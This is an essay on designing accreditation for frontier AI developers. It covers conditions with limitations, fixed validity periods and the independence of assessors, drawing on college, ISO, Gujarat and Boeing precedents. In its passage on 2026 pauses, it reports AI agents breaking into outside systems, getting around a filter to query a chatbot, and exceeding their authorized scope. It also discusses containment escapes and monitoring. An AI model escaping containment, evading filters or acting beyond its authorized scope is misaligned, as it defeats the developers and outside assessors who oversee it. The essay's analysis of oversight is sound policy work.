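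Under the ISO rule, a developer whose containment failed in a trial wouldn't get a certificate just by promising to fix the problem. The rule's weak point is that an assessor who wants to please the client can classify a major fault as minor. An AI accreditor could make this harder by listing in advance the faults that always count as major, such as an escape from containment that nobody noticed.

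An accreditor could also be stricter with newcomers. Several college accreditors told GAO that denying initial accreditation to colleges that fall short is a key way they make sure new applicants meet minimum standards. Refusing a newcomer does less damage than withdrawing an accreditation that customers and students already rely on.

### A condition on an AI developer

The U.S. Department of Education recently imposed conditions on accreditors themselves, in a form that would suit AI. In October 2026 it found that two accreditors of career colleges fell short on 21 and 17 of its criteria, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies* (2026). It continued to recognize both for 12 months but barred them from accrediting new colleges during that time. One had to put about 300 applications on hold. Both must certify their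 compliance every month, and the department can immediately end its recognition of either one for missing a single certification.

Colleges that the two accreditors already accredited can carry on and add programmes. The limitation keeps any mistakes the accreditors make from affecting more colleges, without punishing current students. A third accreditor, which had 10 findings, got the same deadline without the limitation.

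Suppose an AI developer has 40 environments in which its models can run code during training and testing. In its self-assessment report, the developer says it has tested their containment. The assessors find records of tests for only 28 of the 40, all done with a model much weaker than the one the developer is about to train. No model has escaped, and the rest of the developer's safety process is sound. The deciding body accredits the developer on the following condition.

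| Part of the condition | What the deciding body writes |
|---|---|
| Finding | The developer tested 28 of 40 environments, with an outdated model. |
| Remedy | Test all 40 with the most capable model available, and repair or close any that fails. |
| Deadline | 30 September, six months after the decision. |
| Evidence | Complete logs of every test, plus the assessors' own tests of ten environments that they choose at random. |
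| Limitation | Until the deciding body confirms fulfilment, no training run in which a model more capable than the one in the old tests can run code. |
| Consequence | Accreditation lapses on 1 October without that confirmation, and the deciding body announces the lapse. |

In August the developer submits logs in which all 40 environments pass. The assessors test their ten and escape from one, through a contractor's server that the developer's specialists had overlooked. If the condition had only required completing the tests, the developer would have met it despite the leak. Under the wording in the table, the developer has to repair the environment and let the assessors try again.

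The ten random tests are useful but can miss leaks. If four of the 40 environments had a leak that the assessors could find, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 70% of the time. If only one had a leak, the chance would be 25%. After finding the first leak, the assessors should therefore test more environments, starting with those that use the same contractor.

The developer then asks for two more months. Because the limitation stays in force, the deciding body can agree without allowing any of the risky runs. The developer loses training time during the delay. Without the limitation, the developer would lose nothing from an extension, while everyone else would be exposed to two more months of training in doubtful environments, much as students bear the risk while a college slowly returns to compliance.

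Accreditation in this example also lapses unless the accreditor acts to renew it. If the accreditor instead had to vote to penalize a company, it could keep postponing the vote. The accreditor would need its own deadline for reviewing the evidence, since a developer shouldn't lose accreditation because the accreditor is short of staff.

The limitation is the hardest part to enforce. It has to exempt the containment tests, which involve running a capable model in these environments. A developer could exploit that exemption by labelling a training run as a test. The assessors would need records of what the developer's computers were doing, and a definition of training based on whether the model was learning from the run.

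### When the developer can walk away

In a voluntary scheme, the developer could respond to all this by leaving. It has a financial reason to comply only if

cost of complying < P(accreditor follows through) × cost of losing accreditation.

Suppose that holding back the training runs costs $500 million and that losing accreditation would cost $2 billion in contracts and insurance. The developer should comply if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the accreditor will follow through. But if nobody relies on the accreditation, losing it might cost only $100 million in embarrassment, and then even a certain lapse isn't enough. (These figures are illustrative.)

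A developer's size also affects the probability in the formula. A scheme that expels one of its six members loses a sixth of its membership and perhaps a larger share of its income, and it may not survive losing its most famous member. The American figures fit this concern. GAO found that withdrawals and probations fell mainly on for-profit colleges with short programmes and fewer than 1,000 students. Losing these colleges would have hurt accreditors least, though the colleges may simply have had worse problems, especially with money.

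Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, has made a similar point about audits. She said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The strongest tool would be a legal duty to fix what assessors find, or a state power to halt a model, as legislators have proposed in California. Without either, government buyers, insurers and large customers could agree in advance to stop dealing with a developer whose accreditation lapses, so that the accreditor would not have to persuade anyone during a dispute.

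Smaller penalties also help because, as Ayres and Braithwaite argued, a regulator is more likely to impose them than drastic ones. American accreditors can act against one programme or campus and leave the rest of a college accredited. An AI accreditor could similarly withdraw accreditation from only a developer's most capable models, rather than expel the whole company.

A developer shouldn't be able to escape a condition by changing accreditors. At present, an American college generally can't switch within two years of probation or a show-cause order. According to Penn Hill Group's *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)* (2026), a summary by a Washington consultancy, the August draft would instead let a college switch unless the Secretary of Education determines that it is doing so for a reason such as evading oversight.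 The department wants more flexibility and competition among accreditors. But motives are hard to prove, and a college with a strict accreditor will always have some respectable reason to prefer another. If several bodies accredit AI developers, a simpler rule would be that any open condition carries over to the new accreditor with the same deadline.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers have already held back the kind of work that the hypothetical condition covers, without any accreditor involved. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*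 (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that month that OpenAI had stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

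These pauses were costly, and they show that a developer can identify a class of risky runs and stop it at short notice. It would therefore not be impractical for an accreditor to require the same. But each company decided for itself which work to stop, what had to change and when to start again. "Several weeks" gives a duration but not what Anthropic had to fix first. OpenAI's September condition did include a test, but the test was whether OpenAI itself was confident.

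Outsiders could check very little of this. They could see whether a company released a model. Reuters reported in September, for example, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. But outsiders had no way to tell whether a training run had stopped or whether similar work continued under another name. The reason for the September pause was also unclear from outside. The Press Trust of India connected it with the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

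An accreditor could have required OpenAI to name the additional safeguards at the start of the pause and to give assessors the records of its computing clusters. Before training resumed, someone outside the company would then have decided whether the safeguards worked.

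## Fixed validity periods

An expiry date deals with faults that the assessors missed and with changes the organization makes after they leave, whereas a condition deals with a fault they found.

### What an expiry date does

A fixed validity period makes the organization argue for renewal. If an accreditation had no end date, an accreditor with doubts about the organization would have to gather evidence, argue for withdrawal and perhaps defend the decision in court.

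Renewal also makes the accreditor look again at organizations that nobody has complained about, including developers whose weak controls haven't caused an incident yet.

Expiry also limits how long a wrong decision lasts, depending on how well renewals catch mistakes. If each renewal has an independent chance p of catching a mistake, the mistake survives for T/p years on average, where T is the length of the period in years. That average is four years with a three-year period and renewals that catch 75% of mistakes, but five years with a one-year period and hasty renewals that catch only 20%. A shorter period can therefore make mistakes last longer if it makes each assessment much shallower.

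An accreditor can also undermine fixed validity periods by letting accreditations continue past their expiry dates while it works through a backlog. A short extension is fair to an organization that applied for renewal in time, but it also needs an end date.

### How long accreditations last

The periods below apply to very different things, from a single degree programme to a whole hospital.

| What the decision covers | Usual or maximum period | Checks in between |
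|---|---|---|
| German degree programmes | 8 years | Follow-up on conditions |
| Swiss universities | 7 years | Follow-up on conditions |
| American colleges | Set by each accreditor, often up to 10 years | Annual data and often a mid-term review |
| Nuclear training programmes | Traditionally 4 years | INPO's separate evaluations of the plant |
| American hospitals (Joint Commission) | About 3 years | Optional visits |
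| ISO management systems | 3 years | Surveillance audits in the first and second years |
| High-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act | Up to 4 or 5 years | The certifier must act if the system stops meeting the requirements |

Long periods are reasonable for universities. A chemistry degree changes slowly, an assessment takes up a lot of professors' time, and it takes years to see how graduates do.

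The EU periods are the only ones in the table that legislators wrote for AI. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to five years for systems in the act's Annex I and four years for those in Annex III. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring. The certifier can extend a certificate only after reassessing the system. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline.

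These certificates cover particular AI systems, so a frontier developer couldn't get one for its safety process as a whole. The act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, so a certificate can last the full four or five years only if the system stays much the same.

Schemes for AI testers and verifiers have shorter terms. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a Singaporean scheme that accredits AI testing firms for 12 months at a time, partly to make them show that they are still competent as the field changes. The first version of California's SB 813, a bill on private verifiers, had a three-year term.

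### How quickly a finding goes out of date

Suppose changes that void a finding arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that none has arrived after t years is e^(−λt). Averaging this over a validity period of T years gives the share of the period for which the finding holds:

share = (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT).

| Rate of voiding changes | 3-month period | 1-year period | 3-year period | 8-year period |
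|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 99% | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| One a year | 88% | 63% | 32% | 12.5% |
| Four a year | 63% | 25% | 8% | 3% |

Even the German validity period works fairly well for an organization that changes once in ten years. But if the organization changes four times a year, an annual certificate is out of date for three-quarters of the time it is valid.

The model assumes that the finding was right on the first day, that changes occur independently at a steady rate, that a single change voids the finding completely, and that nobody reassesses before the period ends. Real changes tend to come in clusters, for instance when a developer introduces a new model. This leaves longer gaps without changes, so a finding would last longer than the formula predicts. But if a developer saves up awkward changes until the assessors have left, the finding would last for less time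 than predicted. A void finding means that the accreditor no longer knows whether the developer is as safe as it was, not that the developer has become less safe. The developer may have replaced a good test with a better one.

### The pace of change at AI developers

METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of model capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't fully check this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

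Anthropic also finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that rate, it would finish about nine a year. If every new model voided a finding, the finding would hold for only 11% of a one-year validity period and 40% of a three-month one. Four months is a short time to estimate a rate from, and some new models may differ too little from the last one to void anything. Still, no calendar period that an accreditor could realistically use would keep up with changes this frequent.

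Developers' rules change less often than their models do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists every version of the company's safety framework since September 2023. Anthropic revised the framework eight times in less than three years, and five of those revisions took effect between February and July 2026.

Suppose an accreditor had approved the first version for three years on the day it took effect. After 13 months, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a general argument that an AI model was far enough from dangerous capabilities. It also extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. The accreditor's findings on those rules would have held for 36% of the approval period, close to the 32% that the model predicts for one change a year.

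The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went further. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level of capability.

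Anthropic now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of what competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own. It promises to delay development only in specified circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The rewrite also added duties, including publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

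Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but it doesn't help an accreditor. If an accreditor had found in January 2026 that Anthropic's rules required it to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, the finding would have been out of date by the end of February, even though its validity period might have run until 2029.

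Most of the other revisions were smaller. Counting only the two large ones, of October 2024 and February 2026, gives about 0.7 changes a year, and counting all eight gives nearly three. For a three-year period, the corresponding shares are 41% and 12%. For a one-year period, they are 71% and 33%. The right count depends on the finding. A minor revision to the threshold for biological weapons would void a finding about that threshold but not most other findings.

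Some changes are improvements, at least by the company's account. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company removed a goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards because it had met the goal almost three months early. An accreditor therefore has to read each changed rule rather than assume it is weaker.

Outside reviewers already struggle to keep up with new models. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the July cutoff, by which time Anthropic had finished training two newer models. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's warning threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research.

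*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The review was still useful because outsiders could learn something from it that was not in Anthropic's own report. But anyone who used it to judge Anthropic in November would have been relying on a description of the company in July.

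### Which parts of a safety process last

Supporters of longer periods can reply that accreditation covers processes, which outlast individual models. A hospital doesn't need a new accreditation for every patient. A developer with a sound way of testing models can use the same method on the next one.

This is true of some parts of a safety process. Anthropic's first framework required the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the framework, and version 3.4 still does. An assessor who examined that officer's powers in 2023 would probably recognize the job today. But even governance commitments change. Anthropic used to promise to show completely unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and in July 2026 it changed this to at least 200 employees. An accreditor that had relied on staff to notice misleading redactions would want to know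 about that change.

Tests for dangerous capabilities become outdated much faster. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and doing so required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that document, notes that the company's best task-based tests in this area had since saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show differences between them.

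The definition of a threshold can also change. Anthropic revised this one in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that steady or slowing overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. "Below the threshold" could therefore mean something different in August than in June.

The reply is weakest when a process stays the same while the models improve. Suppose a developer isolates its test environments in the same way for three years. Findings that the procedure exists and that staff follow it would hold throughout. But a finding that the procedure is adequate might no longer be true in the second year, when a more capable model arrives, and the developer's paperwork would not show the change. University courses don't have the same problem because students' abilities don't increase as quickly.

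The reply therefore supports long validity periods for findings about who has authority, how staff report concerns and whether the company keeps proper records, but not for findings about whether tests and barriers are good enough. Brundage and colleagues similarly would reserve periodic deep assessments for elements that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

### Conduct between assessments

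An organization can also change its behaviour without changing any rule. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) tested whether hospitals perform differently during surprise visits by Joint Commission surveyors. It compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

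In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. At major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in the surrounding weeks.

Selection can't easily explain this result, because the study compared each hospital with itself and the hospitals didn't choose the week. The effect was small, though, and its 95% confidence interval (0.01 to 0.22 points) barely excluded zero. Other measures of patient safety didn't change significantly, so nobody knows what the staff did differently, though they may have paid more attention.

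The study suggests that assessors see an organization performing slightly better than its average, even when they arrive unannounced. An AI developer would usually have plenty of warning, since outsiders need accounts, security clearance and somebody to explain the systems. However, computers keep detailed logs. An assessor who arrives in March can examine how the developer configured a test in November, when nobody was visiting, if the developer kept the logs and doesn't choose which ones to show.

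### Alternatives to a long fixed period

The simplest alternative is a shorter term. Its main drawback is that it takes more of assessors' time. METR needed 11 weeks to investigate one question at one company. If a full accreditation took only that long, a developer would be under assessment for 21% of the year on a yearly cycle and 42% on a six-monthly cycle.

Short intervals can also make assessments worse. When Anthropic dropped its three-month evaluation cycle in 2024, it explained that the cycle had pushed teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. It also admitted that one round had finished three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability. A company has an interest in being tested less often, but the problem is plausible, and outside assessors on a tight schedule would probably have it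 too.

Surveillance costs less because each visit covers only part of the process. It is good at catching long-lasting faults that nobody has noticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in a classifier meant to block dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A yearly check at a fixed date would have had a 92% chance of falling within a gap of that length, compared with 31% for a check every three years and 11% for one every eight years. These figures assume that the assessors looked at the right classifier and would have recognized the fault, which would be difficult in a short visit.

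Event-triggered reassessment starts a new review when a specified change occurs, regardless of schedule. German universities must report significant changes to an accredited programme, and the Accreditation Council then decides whether the accreditation still covers the changed programme. Anthropic's 2024 framework combined an event trigger with a time limit. It called for a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts both computing power and more efficient methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model.

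Under the current framework, Anthropic must also publish an analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic does these assessments itself and decides what counts as significant.

It can be hard to tell whether an event has occurred. Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus that it had met its research threshold. A day earlier, it had published a system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which, Zinner reports, it judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's expected progress and the second a single model. But Anthropic's framework requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed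 the threshold. Read literally, that requirement might not have applied. An accreditor would do better to use events that are harder to dispute, such as the start of a training run above a certain size, a model's first access to a new kind of tool, or an escape from a test environment.

Triggers also create a lot of work if every one leads to a full assessment. Three new models in four months would mean three 11-week reviews, or 33 weeks of work in about 17 weeks. Reviewing only what the change affects would take less work, but a developer could then split a large change into several small ones that each fall below the trigger. To prevent this, the accreditor should count small changes together when deciding whether the trigger has been met.

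Continuous monitoring is the most far-reaching alternative to fixed validity periods. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated checks for things that change constantly, such as a system's settings and how it responds to requests from outside software. People can also do some of the monitoring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. Embedding evaluators would largely remove the difference between inspection weeks and other weeks.

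Continuous verification is also the most intrusive option. The developer has to give outsiders a permanent connection to its systems, which thieves could try to exploit. Automated checks produce false alarms that somebody must investigate, and they cover only what a computer can measure. Evaluators who spend every day at a company may come to see things as its staff do. Brundage and colleagues place continuous verification in the highest levels of their assurance scheme, and they don't consider those levels feasible yet.

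### Combining dates and triggers

The decay model suggests that expiry dates are needed even with good triggers, because renewal catches changes that the triggers missed. Suppose voiding changes arrive four times a year and the accreditor takes a month to review each one. If the developer reports every change, its findings are current about 75% of the time. If it fails to report one change in five, and nobody notices the missing ones until renewal, its findings are current just under 30% of the time with a three-year validity period and about half the time with a one-year period. Expiry dates therefore matter more when reporting is unreliable.

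Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. An accreditor could apply this to each finding separately, so that the fastest-changing part of the process doesn't force a reassessment of the rest. The periods below are illustrative.

| Finding | Latest expiry | Lapses earlier if |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team can stop a training run | 3 years | The company changes who has that authority |
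| Staff follow the isolation procedure | 1 year | The company moves its tests to new systems or a new contractor |
| The isolation is strong enough | 6 months | The company runs a model more capable than the one the assessors used to test it |
| The filters block dangerous requests | 6 months | The company replaces a filter or releases a more capable model |

A lapse in the third row could limit the accreditation rather than end it. The limitation would be the same kind as in the example of the 40 test environments, and would last until the isolation passed a new test.

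## Who selects, pays and gives access to the assessor

Conditions and expiry dates help only if the assessor can see a fault and is willing to report it. An organization can influence the result by choosing the assessor, paying the fee or deciding what the assessor sees.

### How the applicant's choice lowers standards

An assessor who writes a critical report may lose the client. An assessor who overlooks a fault may lose its reputation or licence, but only if somebody finds out. Leaving aside professional pride, which restrains many people, it pays an assessor to be lenient when

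P(a critical report loses the client) × value of the client > P(someone discovers the missed fault) × cost of discovery.

Suppose a client is worth $2 million to an assessor, and a critical report has a 30% chance of losing that client. The report's expected cost to the assessor is $600,000. If being caught writing a lenient report would cost the assessor $4 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, leniency has an expected cost of $200,000. With these illustrative figures, the assessor loses less money by being lenient. The chance of being caught may well be low for AI. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about this summer's hacking failures only because the companies involved chose to disclose them. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification.

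An applicant for accreditation mostly wants to pass, so assessors who compete for applicants have a reason to be cheap and lenient. Standards can fall even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each one mistakenly passes 20% of unfit applicants, and an applicant can quietly drop an assessor who is about to refuse it. An unfit applicant who tries three assessors then has a 49% chance of passing (1 − 0.8³), and one who tries five has a 67% chance. These figures assume that assessors make their mistakes independently, but shopping around can help an applicant even if they don't. A scheme can limit shopping around by making applicants disclose every assessor they have engaged, including those they dismissed.

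Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

But assessors can also benefit from a reputation for strictness. If investors or customers trust a strict assessor more, applicants may pay extra for its approval. This is more likely to work when outsiders can tell strict assessors from lenient ones, which is difficult when failures are rare.

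### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when the audited party loses control over its auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

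Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample.

The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities. A random half kept the old system, and the other half had new rules for two years:

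- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

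Near the end, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

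The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. 39% of auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at the plants with the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half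 times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also increased the estimated reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment measured only the combined effect of random assignment, the central pool and the repeat readings. The sample was too small to test each separately, so the researchers introduced them together.

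The evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the rechecks, is weaker. The bonus began a year after the other three changes, and the pollution that auditors reported at the treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But no comparison group had the other three changes without the bonus, so something else that changed between the two years could have contributed. Auditors at plants under the old system also reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants, which suggests that rechecks help.

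The parts probably depend on each other. Random assignment stops a plant from rewarding a lenient auditor with next year's contract, but the plant could still offer a bribe. Rechecks make a bribe riskier for the auditor to accept. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 20% would raise the expected cost of leniency from $200,000 to $800,000, more than the $600,000 that keeping the client is worth. A central pool without random assignment would leave plants free to shop for a lenient auditor.

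Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money to pay AI evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A legislature that adopted only the pool couldn't expect the results of the Gujarat experiment. Also, the money in the Gujarat pool was raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test how independent the auditors would be if the industry funded the pool and could lobby to shrink it.

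Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. An AI accreditor could copy the rechecks for some findings, for instance by having a second team repeat an attempt to break out of a test environment. A judgement that a safety procedure is adequate would be harder to recheck, and paying assessors for accuracy makes little sense where nobody can measure it. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity.

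### Boeing and delegation to the maker's own staff

American aviation law lets a manufacturer's own employees act as assessors, which goes further than letting the manufacturer hire an outside one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, can authorize these employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. They applied the FAA's rules, but Boeing paid and managed them.

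Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed didn't know how much its role had grown. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a warning about excessive self-certification and commercial influence on safety.

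Delegation was only one of several causes of the accidents. The FAA delegates because it has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, and flying became much safer during decades in which it did so. Congress responded to the accidents by keeping delegation but giving the FAA more control over the employees who do the delegated work.

Outside accreditation differs from delegation in who employs the assessor. If a regulator let an AI developer's safety team approve models on the regulator's behalf, that would be delegation, however good the team was. An engineer who rejects her own company's design may delay her colleagues' project and harm her career. An outside assessor who rejects a design may lose a contract, but has other clients and an employer who can defend the finding.

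Lack of information was a separate problem in the Boeing case. The officials who decided on pilot training worked for the government and were independent of Boeing, but they couldn't evaluate a change they didn't know about.

### Pressure on the assessors of AI developers

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that the developers will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that she was hearing from evaluators who felt they had to be careful if they wanted to be given access again.

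This is believable evidence of pressure, since an assessor gains little by casting doubt on its own independence, although METR could benefit from a law guaranteeing access. It isn't evidence that anyone softened a report. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a risk threshold.

Paying assessors from a pool wouldn't remove the dependence on goodwill that Saurous described. Even a nonprofit that charges nothing needs the developer to give it access again. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, says that several companies have voluntarily given outsiders access to models before release. A developer can therefore punish a critical report without withholding any money, by inviting a different assessor next time.

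Developers have few assessors to choose from. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that small assessors are especially vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. An assessor with three developers as clients would lose a third of its clients if it offended one. The scarcity of assessors also gives them some bargaining power, because a developer that has promised an independent review needs somebody credible to do it.

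Developers can also influence the criteria and which subjects are assessed. A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-written by Bogen, warns about capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast. Capture means that the people who are supposed to check an industry come to serve its interests. A regulatory moat is a rule that protects established companies from competition. For example, large developers might help write criteria that match what they already do but that a smaller company can't afford to meet. The paper also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. An assessor asked only about biological weapons could report on them honestly and never examine whether the model discriminates.

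Lawmakers have begun to consider taking the choice of assessor away from developers, and an expert panel in California has suggested that the state might assign assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could carry out the rechecks that a scheme like Gujarat's needs.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would put their own capital behind the risk assessment. An insurer that has to pay for an accident has good reason to want an accurate assessment. But insurers limit how much they will pay, so they have no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that limit or a thousand times.

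### The case for letting developers choose

The developer usually knows best what expertise an assessment needs. Judging whether a network is isolated takes different expertise from judging how much a model would help someone grow a virus. According to Jefferson Public Radio, evaluation guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at the Center for Democracy & Technology call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wants developers to be able to bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, given the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications.

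Letting a developer choose its assessor can also be faster. A developer that has worked with an assessor before has already agreed a contract, vetted the staff and explained its systems. Doing this with an assessor sent by a public body might take months, by which time the developer could have trained another model. Using the same few people also means fewer outsiders learn the company's secrets.

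O'Shaughnessy adds that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. A developer that chose its assessor may listen more willingly to advice about how the company works.

These are good reasons to give developers some say over qualifications and timing, but they don't require letting developers choose their own assessor. A public body could approve assessors for each specialty in advance, arrange their contracts and security checks, and draw one at random when a developer needs an assessment. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as an assessor's recent work for a rival. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI, although longer assignments also make it easier for assessors to grow friendly with the staff.

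If only two groups are qualified in a field, the draw will be fairly predictable. Assignment would still help, because neither group could win the next job by being lenient.

### What each kind of access can verify

An assessor chosen at random and paid by the state can still verify very little if the developer decides what to show. The developer could withhold every test record that shows a lapse, and even an excellent assessor would then find no fault.

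Much outside testing has used black-box access, in which the assessor can send a model requests and read its answers but can't look inside it. In comments on a draft Californian report, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) cited research by Casper and colleagues that found such access insufficient for a rigorous audit. The access an assessor needs depends on the claim being assessed.

| Claim | Access the assessor needs | What a selected set of documents could hide |
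|---|---|---|
| The company has a procedure | The document and its earlier versions | That someone wrote it just before the visit |
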